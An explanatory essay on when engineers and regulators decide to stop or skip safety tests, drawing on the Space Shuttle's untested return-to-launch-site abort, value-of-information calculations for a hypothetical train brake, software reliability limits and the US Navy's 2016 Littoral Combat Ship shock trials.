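# Deciding to stop testing a safety assumption because the test is costly or dangerous

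## What it means to stop testing a safety assumption

Organisations that build or license dangerous machinery rely on safety tests, but some tests are very expensive, and a few could kill people or wreck the thing being tested. Engineers and regulators therefore sometimes skip a test and accept the safety claim on other evidence. Such decisions occur in shipbuilding, aviation, medicine, nuclear power and offshore drilling, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make them too. The first flight of the Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable spacecraft, in April 1981 is an early and fairly clear example.

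### The abort that nobody flew

Columbia made the first Space Shuttle launch on 12 April 1981, with John Young in command and Robert Crippen as pilot. Rockets meant for people usually fly without a crew first, as The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle Astronaut Bob Crippen Describes Columbia's First Flight* (2021) points out, but the Shuttle did not. NASA therefore had no data from a real Shuttle launch, and Crippen recalled in NASA's *Oral History Transcript* (2006) that "all we had to go on was the engineering data".

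The return-to-launch-site abort, or RTLS, was an emergency manoeuvre that existed only on paper and in simulators. The Shuttle's crew would use it if one of the three main engines failed in roughly the first four minutes of the climb. Bryan O'Connor, a former Shuttle commander who later directed the programme, described the steps to Tim Furniss of the magazine *Flight International*. The crew would have to wait for the two solid-fuel boosters to burn out, about two minutes after launch, before pressing the abort button. The Shuttle would keep heading away from Florida to use up propellant, then pitch around until its engines pointed the way it was travelling. For a time it would fly backwards at about four times the speed of sound while the engines slowed it. It would then start back towards the coast, shut down its engines with less than 2% of excess propellant left, drop the external tank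 and glide to a runway at Kennedy Space Center, about 25 minutes after launch.

This was official procedure before anyone had flown a Shuttle into space. NASA's *Flight Procedures Handbook Ascent Aborts* (1980) covered it fourteen months before the launch, and Crippen listed it first among the abort modes in NASA's *It's "GO" for Young, Crippen & Columbia*, a set of interview excerpts from March 1981.

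Some planners wanted to try an RTLS (return to launch site) abort on the first shuttle flight. According to FOX 9's *6 things to know about the first space shuttle flight*, the astronauts rejected the idea. Young reportedly saw no need to "practice bleeding", and later added, "Let's not practice Russian roulette, because you may have a loaded gun there." FOX 9 gives no source for either remark, so the wording may have been polished in retelling. The National Space Society's *When We Never Left Earth* gives a similar account, qualified with "apparently", in which Young refused to fly a short suborbital mission. It is easier to believe that people at NASA seriously discussed a flight test, because *A Nightmare Option at NASA*, a 1996 Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Crippen offered to fly an RTLS on a later mission and NASA turned him down.

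The manoeuvre stayed in the procedures. Loren Shriver, an astronaut who had become a Shuttle manager, told the Associated Press that it was too dangerous to test in flight but should work, based on computer models and simulations. O'Connor said it had "all been certified by analysis, but we've never flown one of those things". But Young warned for years that an RTLS would need a couple of miracles, and in 1996 NASA's independent Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel called the procedure "fraught with potential for error".

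The Shuttle flew 135 times, and no crew ever had to attempt a return-to-launch-site (RTLS) abort. One came close in August 1994, when computers shut down Endeavour's engines 1.9 seconds before launch. According to AmericaSpace's *‘I Wouldn’t Call it Fear’* (2014), the crew would have faced the programme's first RTLS if the shutdown had come a couple of seconds later, with the boosters alight. Because the emergency never arose, the Shuttle's record is not evidence that the manoeuvre would have worked.

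### The basic terms

A *validation test* checks whether a system behaves safely under the conditions it will meet in use. Testing an RTLS this way would have meant flying one on purpose in a real Shuttle, because a simulator can only reproduce what engineers have put into it. O'Connor told Furniss that in the even riskier aborts that follow the loss of two or three engines, a crew might land safely in the simulator and then hear from the instructors that the real wings would have come off at 3.5 g (3.5 times the force of gravity).

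A *safety-relevant assumption* is a belief about a system that must be true for the safety claim to hold. NASA's claim was, roughly, that a Shuttle could lose one engine during the climb and still bring its crew home. For the first few minutes of the first flight, that claim depended on the belief that the vehicle could turn around and fly back.

The *margin* is the gap between what a system can withstand and what it has to withstand. Explaining the RTLS in 1981, Crippen mentioned a 2 g pull-up on the way home. O'Connor said the wings could withstand 3.5 g, which leaves a margin of about 1.5 g. The two men were speaking years apart, so this is an illustration, not an engineering figure. The propellant margin was thinner, at under 2%.

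The *demonstrated level* is the most severe condition at which a test has shown the system to work. In 1981, NASA had no demonstrated level for an engine failure during a Shuttle launch. Challenger lost an engine during launch in 1985 and still reached a usable orbit, lower than planned. But this was a malfunction, not a test, and it happened too late in the climb for the crew to turn back, so NASA learned little about the RTLS from it.

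The *unverified margin* is the part of a claimed margin that rests on analysis or judgement because no test has reached it. It is often only the part above the demonstrated level, but for the RTLS it was the whole margin.

*Closure* is the decision to stop testing a safety question and treat it as settled. NASA closed the question of whether the Space Shuttle's return-to-launch-site (RTLS) abort would work when it certified the manoeuvre by analysis and chose not to fly it. NASA still tried to reduce the need for the manoeuvre. By the mid-1990s, its engineers were simulating ways to make a transatlantic abort available earlier in the climb, because it was much more like a normal landing.

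### What a dropped test changes

When Young refused, NASA gave up the chance to find out whether Columbia could turn round and fly home. His refusal had no effect on the spacecraft's ability to do so.

The first flight shows in two ways how far a system's real condition can differ from what its operators believe. When the boosters lit, a pressure wave bounced back and pushed Columbia's body flap, a control surface under the engines, well past the point where its hydraulics should have failed. The flap held because it was tougher than its designers had intended, but nobody knew that until afterwards. During the return to Earth, Columbia was in worse condition than its operators believed. Young told collectSPACE's *L+25 Years* (2006) that hot gas had got into the right wheel well, close to the tyres and all three hydraulic systems, and buckled the landing-gear door. He learned of the damage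 more than a decade later and said, "So, we were lucky, and we didn't know it at the time."

Young said the crew would have ejected if they had known how far the flap had moved. Crippen did not think anyone could survive ejecting while the boosters were burning, because the seats would have dropped them through the exhaust. So the crew might have died if they had read the flap's position correctly but underestimated its strength. More information is usually better, but it helps through the decisions people base on it, and a test can be valued by its effect on those decisions.

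Dropping a test does not damage the thing under test, as running it can. The danger is that people may later treat the missing result as if it had been a good one.

### Five ways for a test not to happen

"They never tested it" can describe at least five situations. The Shuttle programme provides real examples of four.

- A *waiver* is formal permission not to meet a test requirement that otherwise applies. To invent a case: NASA's rules demand a flight test of every abort mode, and an official signs an exemption for the RTLS.
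- A *deferral* postpones a test that remains required. NASA's *Space Shuttle Mission STS-1 Press Kit* (1981) put the first three landings on a dry lake bed and left the first landing on a concrete runway to the fourth flight.
- *Substitution* accepts analysis, smaller tests or earlier data in place of the required test. Launch teams rehearsed with the baskets that would slide astronauts away from a burning launch pad by filling them with weights and dummies, because riding them was risky, as Smithsonian magazine's *5…4…3…2…Abort* describes.
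- An organisation can stop a test series early. Crippen said before the first flight that one significant failure would bring the crew home on the second day, and a couple of them probably on the fifth orbit, with the remaining tests undone.
- An organisation can also never plan the test. Technicians pulled on the critical heat-shield tiles to check that they were stuck fast, but not on the tiles covering the pods around the smaller manoeuvring engines, and some of those came off.

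The RTLS fits substitution best, but not perfectly, because the flight test seems never to have got beyond a proposal and there may have been no requirement to waive.

It matters in practice which of these has happened, because somebody still has to run a deferred test. Young told questioners in March 1981 that the first mission would cover about 130 of some 170 flight objectives, so anyone could see that about 40 remained. Little went wrong, and the crew accomplished everything planned for that flight, according to NASA's *40 Years Ago*. When nobody planned a test, there is no such list of what remains. An outsider would have to know a good deal about tiles to notice that technicians had skipped the pods.

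Even so, the choice about the tiles was defensible. Crippen explained in his NASA interview that the tiles on the pods were mainly there to keep the spacecraft reusable, and that losing some would probably mean a little heat damage at worst. When he opened the cargo doors in orbit and saw the gaps, he did not worry much, because he knew about the pull tests on the critical tiles underneath. People on the ground worried much more, because they wondered whether tiles had come off the bottom as well.

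### The grounds for dropping one

People give five main reasons for dropping a safety test: it costs too much money, takes too long, could hurt someone, could damage the system, or would teach them nothing. In practice people combine these reasons, but it helps to consider each separately because answering one may not answer the others.

Young's two reported remarks are examples of different objections. The Russian roulette remark is about harm to people. "Practice bleeding" sounds more like a complaint that the test would teach nothing, since it would reproduce the injury without making anyone better at surviving it. A version of the test without the crew might satisfy someone who fears for their safety, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the test is pointless.

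NASA considered leaving the crew out of the first flight. Young remembered "many, many meetings" at which people argued for an uncrewed launch, until John Yardley, the programme manager at headquarters, said that he would not bring the spacecraft across California with nobody in it. Yardley was presumably thinking of the people below. If so, concern for them ruled out the option that would have spared the crew, and a decision-maker who writes down only "too dangerous" will lose sight of that trade-off. Young thought that flying with a crew was probably the safer choice.

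Apart from the danger to the crew, possible damage to Columbia was a serious concern in 1981. NASA planned to use it for all four test flights, so losing it would have halted the programme. The agency had also designed the first flight to keep the loads on the structure as low as possible, which is hard to reconcile with flying backwards at several times the speed of sound.

Money and delay would also have counted against an RTLS flight, though they do not appear in the accounts of Young's refusal. The flight would have used up an external tank and ended after 25 minutes, with none of the tests in orbit done, at a time when Young was saying that NASA needed to get the Shuttle operational as soon as practical. Delay is a reason to defer a test, since a test that would hold up this launch may fit in before the next one. Deferral is less likely to help with expense, because a test that is too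 expensive now will probably still be too expensive next year.

Anyone who calls the test Russian roulette is also expressing serious doubt about the assumption. If NASA had been sure that the RTLS worked, flying one would not have been especially dangerous. Shriver's position, that the manoeuvre was too risky to try and yet ought to work, is coherent up to a point. A procedure that would succeed four times in five is worth having when the alternative is ditching in the Atlantic, but nobody would choose to fly it for practice. Such a procedure is only "probably survivable", though, and the people who depend on it ought to know that. Shuttle crews seem to have known, since O'Connor admitted to a "little bit of doubt" that the manoeuvre would succeed if a crew ever had to fly it.

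### The questions to answer

Anyone who proposes to drop a safety test has to work through several questions. Their order matters somewhat, because answering the earlier ones makes the later ones easier to settle.

1. What is the test worth, given what people would do differently after seeing the result?
2. Whom could the test injure, and what could it break?
3. Could analysis or earlier data answer the same question?
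4. Has anyone tried out that replacement while the real test was still available?
5. Who has the authority to let the test go, and what must that person put on record?
6. How should people operate the system while part of its margin remains unverified?
7. How have decisions like this one gone wrong before?

Developers of AI models face the same questions when a safety evaluation is slow, expensive, or causes harm while it runs, and they also need someone with the authority to stop it. Whether dropping a particular test is justified depends on the answers to those questions.

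## Working out what a test is worth before dropping it

A safety test is worth doing only if at least one possible result would change what somebody does next. A flight test of the Shuttle's return-to-launch-site abort might not have met that condition. NASA had no other option for a crew that lost an engine in the first minutes of the climb, so it would presumably have kept the manoeuvre in its procedures even if the test had gone badly. The test would have been more useful if it had exposed a fault NASA could fix. Decision theory offers a way to weigh the chance of finding such a fault against the cost of the test.

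### The value of a test

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer developed ways of applying probability to the economics of sampling, including the value of information. Ronald Howard gave a short account of the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Claude Shannon's measure of information, which communications engineers already had, depends only on probabilities. Howard pointed out that by this measure, losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally likely. He wanted a measure that also took account of the consequences.

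His solution was to compare how well a decision-maker can expect to do with the information and without it. For a safety test, the comparison is between two expected losses. (An expected loss is each possible loss multiplied by its probability, all added together.)

The value of a test is the expected loss from choosing the best action now, minus the expected loss from choosing the best action after seeing the result.

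In symbols:

V = minₐ E[L(a)] − Σₓ P(x) · minₐ E[L(a) | x]

Here *a* is an action, such as fielding a system or redesigning it, and L(a) is the resulting loss. P(x) is the probability of test result *x*, and E[L(a) | x] is the expected loss from an action given that result. "Min" means that people pick the action with the smallest expected loss. If the same action is best after every result, the two halves are equal and the test is worth nothing. V is never negative, because people can ignore a result, but they still have to subtract the cost of running the test from V.

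In Howard's main example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, yet learning the rival bid would add 27 times as much to the expected profit as learning its own costs. Knowing the rival bid lets the company control whether it wins, whereas knowing its costs only saves it from winning a bad contract. The value of a test therefore depends on what people can do with the answer, so the biggest uncertainty about a system is not always the one most worth testing.

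Howard also found that learning both facts was worth slightly more than the two separate values added together. An organisation that reviews its tests one at a time could therefore drop two that were worth running as a pair. According to *The Value of Sequential Information*, when people buy information in stages, the first piece is worth more than it would be alone because it also helps them decide whether to buy the next.

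### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to put a new train brake into service, and its engineers think there is a 2% chance that the design has a serious defect. If it does, using the brake would cost $1,000m in accidents and recalls. A redesign would cost $60m and certainly remove any defect. The company could also run a test that catches 80% of defects and wrongly fails 5% of sound designs.

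Without the test, the company should field the brake, because the expected loss is $20m (2% of $1,000m) and a redesign costs $60m. With the test, the company fields the brake if it passes and redesigns it if it fails. There are then four possible outcomes.

| True state | Test result | Probability | What the company does | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | Fail | 1.6% | Redesigns | $60m | $0.96m |
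| Defective | Pass | 0.4% | Fields it | $1,000m | $4.00m |
| Sound | Fail | 4.9% | Redesigns needlessly | $60m | $2.94m |
| Sound | Pass | 93.1% | Fields it | $0 | $0 |

The expected loss is now $7.9m, so the test is worth $12.1m. If it costs $9m, the company should run it.

A failed test would raise the chance of a defect from 2% to about 25%, so the failure would still be a false alarm about three times in four. The company should redesign the brake anyway, because a 25% chance of losing $1,000m is much worse than a certain loss of $60m.

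Howard recommended pricing perfect information first, because no experiment can be worth more than that. A perfect test of the brake would be worth $18.8m, because the company would redesign only the 2% of brakes that needed it, at an average cost of $1.2m. The company could turn down a $25m test without asking how accurate it was.

Now suppose the test has a 1% chance of doing $500m of harm, perhaps by derailing a train near houses. That adds $5m to the expected cost, bringing it to $14m, so the company should not run the test.

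### How far the answer depends on the inputs

The table below changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Value of the test |
|---|---|
| Original example | $12.1m |
| Test catches only 50% of defects | $6.5m |
| Test wrongly fails 20% of sound designs | $3.3m |
| Redesign costs $140m | $6.9m |
| Chance of a defect is 1% | $4.6m |
| Chance of a defect is 6% | $42.3m |
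| Chance of a defect is 25% | $0 |

Redesign usually gets more expensive as a project goes on, so delay can make a good test worthless. The $9m test of the brake stops paying for itself once a redesign costs more than about $108m. Above about $246m the test has no value, because the company would field the brake even if it failed the test. An engineer who says late in a project that testing is pointless may well be right, though the test might have been worth a lot a year earlier.

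The test's value depends most on the chance of a defect before the test, which statisticians call the prior. The test is worth most when the prior is 6%, where fielding the brake and redesigning it look equally good. Above about 23%, the company should redesign whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. Below about 0.4%, it is also worth nothing, because even after a failure the chance of a defect would be under 6%, and the expected loss from fielding the brake would be less than the $60m cost of a redesign.

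The test was often meant to establish a prior below 0.4%, yet somebody who is already that confident can use the formula to show that testing is pointless. The formula is correct, but it assumes that the confidence is justified.

Such low figures are suspect for several reasons. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) warned in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* that very low failure probabilities usually come with large uncertainties. Failure rates from older equipment carry over to a new system only if its builders take at least as much care. Risk models of new systems also tend to miss failure modes that nobody has thought of. And analysts often build these models to show that a system is safe enough, so they have less reason to keep working once the answer looks good.

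Even a moderate prior can change the decision. In the brake example, the $9m test is worth running if the chance of a defect is above about 1.6%. Including the possible derailment raises that threshold to about 2.3%. Few engineers could say whether a new design is above or below either figure. It is therefore sensible to calculate the test's value for several priors, including that of the most worried competent person involved. If one expert says 0.1%, another says 4% and the company trusts them equally, it should use the average of about 2%. The test then has considerable value, even though the first expert would see none.

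### Who pays for the test and who bears the loss

So far the company has borne every loss itself. Suppose instead that it would bear only 30% of the $1,000m loss, with passengers and taxpayers bearing the rest, but would still pay for the whole redesign. Its expected loss is then $6m without the test and $5.1m with it, so the test is worth $0.9m to the company. Because the test costs $9m, the company will refuse to run it, even though it is worth $12.1m to everyone combined.

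This can happen even if everyone at the company is honest and does the arithmetic correctly. The $9m test would pay for itself only if the company bore at least about 81% of the loss. If it bore less than about 24%, it would put the brake into service even after a failed test, so even a free test would be of no use to it.

A company can also have an incentive to run a test that does more harm than good. If it bore the full loss from a defective brake but none of the harm from a derailment during testing, it would run the dangerous version of the test. It would gain $3.1m on average, while the people living beside the track would bear an expected loss of $5m.

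Howard and Matheson also reprinted a 1980 paper in which Howard argued that nobody may impose a large risk on other people without their consent. He proposed letting courts forbid such a risk unless the person imposing it had insurance to cover the damages. Insurance for the full loss would largely remove the brake company's bad incentive if the insurer charged less for a tested brake. A regulator could also order the test. In either case somebody has to estimate the prior, and the company, which probably knows most about it, could give an optimistic estimate that leaves other people at risk.

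### What a run of successes can show

The brake example treats a test as a single event with two results, but engineers often run many trials and want to know what they can conclude if none fails. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/n. So by the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/n. If the true probability were higher, a run that long without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

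So 300 clean trials support a claim of no more than about one failure in 100, and 3,000 support one in 1,000. The rule is an approximation and works badly for very small numbers of trials. After one clean trial, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, so a single safe return-to-launch-site abort would have ruled out very little. As Youngblood and Dezfuli observed, one success shows only that the reliability is not zero. A failed flight might still have been informative, since a single trial has a good chance of exposing a fault that appears half the time.

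A very low prior is also hard to support from experience. Under this rule, the company would need about 750 comparable designs, none with a serious defect, to justify a prior below 0.4% for the brake from its track record alone.

Running the most critical systems until they fail would take impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that developers could rarely afford more than ten.

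Such a strict requirement can be reasonable, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Civil aircraft rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, which means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a much weaker requirement for each would be hard to defend.

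Software engineers have tried to avoid this problem by using reliability growth models, which use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable a program will be after further repairs. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance of failure on each input had fallen from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. They projected that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time helps with systems that receive an input once a day or once a month, but it helps less with flight controls, which receive ten or more a second.

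### Arguments from other evidence

Besides trials, engineers rely on experience with similar systems, mathematical proofs about parts of the software, and knowledge of how carefully its developers built it. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining such evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone does, but thought it still fell well short of the most demanding requirements. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, proposed designing systems with few interacting parts so that formal proofs and reliability calculations become manageable.

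In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) gave more weight to the possibility that a program contains no relevant faults. Good practice and formal proof are evidence for this "probability of perfection", though they are weak evidence of how often an imperfect program would fail. The distinction matters most for systems with long lives, because the risk from even a small failure rate accumulates over the years, and a faultless program doesn't carry that risk.

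Suppose this kind of evidence makes engineers 90% sure that a program is perfect, and they believe that any fault would appear once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 clean trials, they can be more than 99% sure. But if the fault would appear only once in ten million uses, the same trials barely change their confidence. The trials have ruled out common faults, but the engineers' confidence that there are no rare ones still comes from the earlier evidence.

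That original confidence may be poorly supported. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry had collected little hard evidence on whether recommended practices worked and kept no record of how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. They also noted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Relying on such tests shifts the doubt to the simulation and to the program that checks each answer.

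Some people had used Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 argument to defend existing certification, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate the required reliability, regulators may as well accept good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed. They thought society could refuse to deploy such a system, deploy it with openly limited confidence, or set a less demanding requirement for its early years. Any of these seems better than keeping an impressive reliability target and accepting evidence that cannot show the system meets it. But it is harder for a regulator to say in public that a certain number of deaths is acceptable, which may be why regulators keep such targets.

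### When to stop testing software

A series of tests is worth continuing only while the next batch can be expected to prevent a loss greater than its cost. Returns usually diminish, because testers tend to find the most troublesome faults first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

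A small improvement may be worth a lot when failure would be very serious, so diminishing returns alone don't justify dropping a test. Failure-free trials can also mislead, because any later repair may introduce a new fault. A cautious team therefore has to run the program for a long time after its last change before relying on the result. A team that keeps making small fixes up to the release date can do a great deal of testing and still know little about the version it ships. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

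### How spacecraft programmes decide

Real organisations seem to do much less arithmetic than this. For *Testing in NASA Human-Rated Spacecraft Programs*, Britton and Schaible (2003) interviewed people involved in testing spacecraft that carry crews, and analysed more than 500 of their responses. They found no firm rules on how much testing to do. Managers weighed the money and time available against the risk they were willing to accept, and one view was that a "well-guided gut instinct works about as well as anything else".

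The factors behind these decisions were fairly consistent. Safety came first, followed by other risks and how well people understood the system. Budgets, schedules and politics also mattered, and could outweigh technical concerns because managers felt those pressures immediately. Most testing happens late in a project, when there are few other places to save time or money, so it is an easy target for cuts. Redesign also costs most at that stage. A late cut may therefore be sound by the formula, even if poor planning pushed the test so late.

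Managers were also more confident in their test programmes than the engineers below them. Britton and Schaible suggested that managers see more of the whole project, while engineers know more about how their own systems work. In terms of the brake example, the two groups may have different priors, and the managers, who have the lower one, make the decision. However, the interviews are biased because test managers and test engineers supplied about 60% of the recorded responses, and they could be expected to think that testing deserves more attention.

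Nobody could easily check who was right, because NASA did not usually track testing as a separate item in its budgets. Britton and Schaible wanted real cost figures for a case study, but the figures they found were either commercially confidential or in a form they could not use. Programmes counted what a test cost to run but not the losses it prevented, so a manager could see the $9m and not the $12.1m. Britton and Schaible thought that a test often looked like good value once the cost of repairing a fault in orbit was included, though it was tempting to skip the test and plan on the repair.

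A delay during a project can also remove much of the usual objection to testing. The original plan for the International Space Station included almost no joint testing of its major sections on the ground. When a delay later left a gap in the schedule, managers used it for a series of such tests, which found problems that engineers could correct before launch. Britton and Schaible advised programmes to keep a ranked list of additional tests ready for such gaps.

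## When running the test can injure people or damage the system

In the brake example, the risk of derailing a train during the test was simply subtracted from the test's value. That works when the danger doesn't depend on whether the brake is sound. But people often expect a test to break a system because they doubt that the system is strong enough, which is what the test is meant to find out. The US Navy's attempts to test a small warship with explosives are a better example of this problem than aircraft evacuation tests, in which volunteers get hurt, or AI tests, some of which have harmed outsiders.

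### The shock trials of 2016

In a full-ship shock trial, the Navy explodes large charges underwater near a new warship with its crew aboard. The ship has to withstand the explosions and "retain required capability", as the Navy put it in Inside Defense's *Littoral combat ship program commences full ship shock trials*. Shock can wreck machinery and electronics without making a hole in the hull, so a ship that stays afloat can still fail the trial.

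The Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) is a small, fast warship for coastal waters. The Navy bought two variants, the three-hulled aluminium Independence and the single-hulled steel Freedom. J. Michael Gilmore, who ran the Pentagon's test office, described their trials to the Senate. In *The Navy's Littoral Combat Ship Program*, Gilmore (2016) explained that neither variant's combat systems were hardened against shock, unlike those of other surface warships, and that the Independence variant's main engines were not hardened either.

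The Navy tested USS Jackson, an Independence-class ship, first, in June and July 2016. It used a 10,000-pound charge for each of three shots (Blenkey, 2016, *Austal-built LCS 6 completes shock trials*). Each shot was more severe than the last, presumably because the Navy moved the charge closer. The third reached 50% of the maximum design level, whereas other classes of ship had been tested to 67%, according to the annual report for 2016 from Gilmore's office, DOT&E.

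Gilmore had approved the lower limit himself. He was worried about the unhardened equipment and how much damage the hull could tolerate compared with a steel one. The Navy argued that it lacked test data and a general understanding of how the unhardened systems would respond to shock. This was a good reason both to be careful and to hold a trial. Before the first shot, the Navy removed some mission systems, strengthened other equipment and corrected construction faults.

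Most of Jackson's unhardened systems kept working or were at least partly working again before the ship returned to port. David Singleton, chief executive of the builder, Austal, said in Maritime Professional's *LCS 6 Completes Full Ship Shock Trials* that the last shot "appears to validate" the ship's ability to operate and survive after an underwater explosion. But the trials reached only half the design shock level, so any claim about a more severe shock still rested on analysis.

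Jackson's limited damage encouraged Gilmore to order a traditional trial for USS Milwaukee, a Freedom ship, with a third shot at two-thirds of the design level. The Navy carried out the first two shots between 29 August and 23 September 2016 and then stopped. It feared that the third would badly damage a lot of unhardened equipment and some hardened equipment, and that repairs would be long and expensive. It also mentioned concern for personnel. The Navy simulated the third shot instead because it believed its computer models could predict the outcome from the first two, according to The Maritime Executive's *LCS Shock Trials Were Less Severe Than Navy Standard* (2016).

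### What the Navy lost by stopping

DOT&E concluded that it could not adequately assess how well the Freedom variant would survive underwater shock. The third shot on Milwaukee would also have let the Navy check an assumption behind an earlier trial on USS Fort Worth, another Freedom ship. That trial examined how well a crew could control damage and get the ship working again after a hit, and its planners had to assume how much harm an underwater explosion would do.

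DOT&E called those assumptions "overly conservative", which suggests that the planners had overestimated the damage. It also said that Milwaukee had performed better than expected in both shots. So the third shot might have had a favorable result for the Navy.

The Navy gave a more positive account in a joint statement by Sean Stackley, its head of acquisition, and Vice Admiral Thomas Rowden, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Oversight, Acquisition, Testing, and Employment of the Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* (2018). They said that "all test objectives were met", that both variants had shown they could survive a 10,000-pound charge exploding close by, and that the Navy had completed all required testing of the ships themselves. This is hard to reconcile with Gilmore's order for a third shot. The weight of the charge also means little without its distance from the ship, since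 all three of Jackson's shots used the same weight.

A better argument for stopping is that the third shot might not have changed much. Gilmore already thought that neither variant would survive high-intensity combat, because one hit could disable too many vital systems at once, and a good result on Milwaukee would not have changed that. It was also late for a major redesign. DOT&E had earlier agreed to move the shock trials from the third and fourth ships to the fifth and sixth, and by December 2016 the Navy had received, started or ordered 26 of the 40 planned ships.

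However, Gilmore reported that both trials had exposed "critical shock deficiencies" that nothing else had identified and that engineers could now correct. A more severe shot could have exposed more of them, and many such faults can presumably be fixed without redesigning the ship. He also rejected replacing the shot with models, because they had failed to predict important aspects of how the two ships and their installed equipment responded.

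A year after the trials, DOT&E was still waiting for the Navy's reports on both trials and had not changed its view of the ships' survivability. The Navy issued a final survivability assessment in June 2019. DOT&E found that weaknesses in how the Navy had validated its models limited the credibility of the results, but it accepted most of the conclusions about where the design was vulnerable and what might be done about it. A model may be accurate enough to find a ship's weak points without being able to predict how severe a shock the ship can take.

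### Whether fear of a test is evidence

John Young's reported remark about Russian roulette implied that he doubted the Shuttle's return-to-launch-site abort. The same reasoning can be applied to any test that people cancel because they expect it to damage the system:

1. The test is no more severe than the conditions that the system is supposed to withstand.
2. A system that can withstand those conditions would come through the test without the damage that people fear.
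3. The people who cancel the test know the system well, and they think such damage is fairly likely.
4. Therefore, people who know the system well think it is fairly likely that the system cannot withstand what it is supposed to.

If this argument works, outsiders should become less confident in a system when its owners cancel a test for fear of damage. The conclusion would be serious for Milwaukee, because the third shot would have reached only two-thirds of the design level, and a ship that fails at that level has no margin.

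The first premise is true of Milwaukee but not of every test. Engineers sometimes push a system past its requirement to find out where it breaks, and they may fear that test even when the system has plenty of margin.

The second premise is more doubtful. The Navy requires only some equipment, which it calls Grade A, to keep working after a shock. An explosion could therefore destroy much of the unhardened equipment without showing that the ship would be lost, or even that it had failed to meet a requirement. Similarly, car makers expect a crash test to wreck the car, and the wreck doesn't show that the passengers would have died. The Navy had also set a lower standard for the LCS than for its other warships, accepting that crews might have to abandon it after damage that would not force them off another ship.

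This reply is partly right, but the Navy also feared significant damage to hardened equipment, which is supposed to survive, so that fear does count against the ship. The unhardened equipment also included Milwaukee's Rolling Airframe Missile system, which shoots down incoming missiles. A ship that loses it to one explosion might not survive the next attack. The Navy's fear is therefore weak evidence about whether Milwaukee would stay afloat, but stronger evidence about whether it could keep fighting.

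To apply the third premise, people must separate how likely the damage is from how much it would cost. Suppose repairs would cost $100m, and planners say the test would cause $30m of damage on average. They must think there is a 30% chance of damage, so they seriously doubt the equipment. If repairs would cost $3bn, the same average implies a chance of only 1%. Planners might call the test "too risky" in either case, but only the first gives outsiders a reason to worry about the margin.

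In a later LCS test, the Navy wanted to see how well the ship could evade torpedoes while towing underwater equipment. According to DOT&E, the exercise torpedo was unlikely to interfere with the towed equipment, but the Navy had only one set for testing, and losing it would have delayed later tests. The Navy decided to simulate the equipment instead. Its concern had little to do with the margin. It helps to ask people who object to a test whether they would run it if they had a spare. If they would, they are probably worried more about losing equipment than about the strength of the system.

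Even a sincere fear of damage may be only modest evidence that the equipment being tested is inadequate. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a ship's hardened equipment is inadequate. Suppose also that the Navy would cancel a severe shot 80% of the time if the equipment were inadequate, and 40% of the time if it were adequate, because repairs to everything else are expensive. After a cancellation, the outsider should raise that estimate to about 33%. If the Navy were equally likely to cancel in both cases, the estimate should stay at 20%.

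The results on the two ships are a reason to keep the adjustment small. Gilmore and the Navy had both worried about Jackson, but it suffered limited damage, and Milwaukee then did better than expected, so their fears seem to have been somewhat exaggerated. If so, the third shot was also less dangerous than the Navy thought, which weakens the reason for cancelling it.

If the Navy's models were good enough to replace the third shot, and they predicted significant damage to hardened equipment, the Navy should have recorded that prediction as a finding against the ship. If they weren't good enough, the Navy had no replacement for the shot. Perhaps the models could predict an expensive repair but not determine how strong the ship was. That might justify cancelling the shot, but the Navy still wouldn't know the ship's strength.

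### A test postponed because the system might fail it

Some people cancel a test because they expect a bad result, even though nothing valuable would be damaged. The Navy had planned four live-fire tests of SeaRAM, the system that the Independence variant uses to shoot down incoming missiles. It would run them on its self-defence test ship, an old destroyer that can operate by remote control with nobody aboard. In June 2016 the Navy postponed the first test indefinitely because models predicted that SeaRAM would perform poorly in the planned scenario.

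The reply about unhardened equipment does not apply to SeaRAM, because SeaRAM's purpose is to stop missiles and the Navy expected it to do that badly. The delay had other causes too. The LCS programme office said it could not afford the air-defence tests, and a new aircraft carrier had priority. But the Navy's prediction that its own system would fail is fairly direct evidence that the system falls short.

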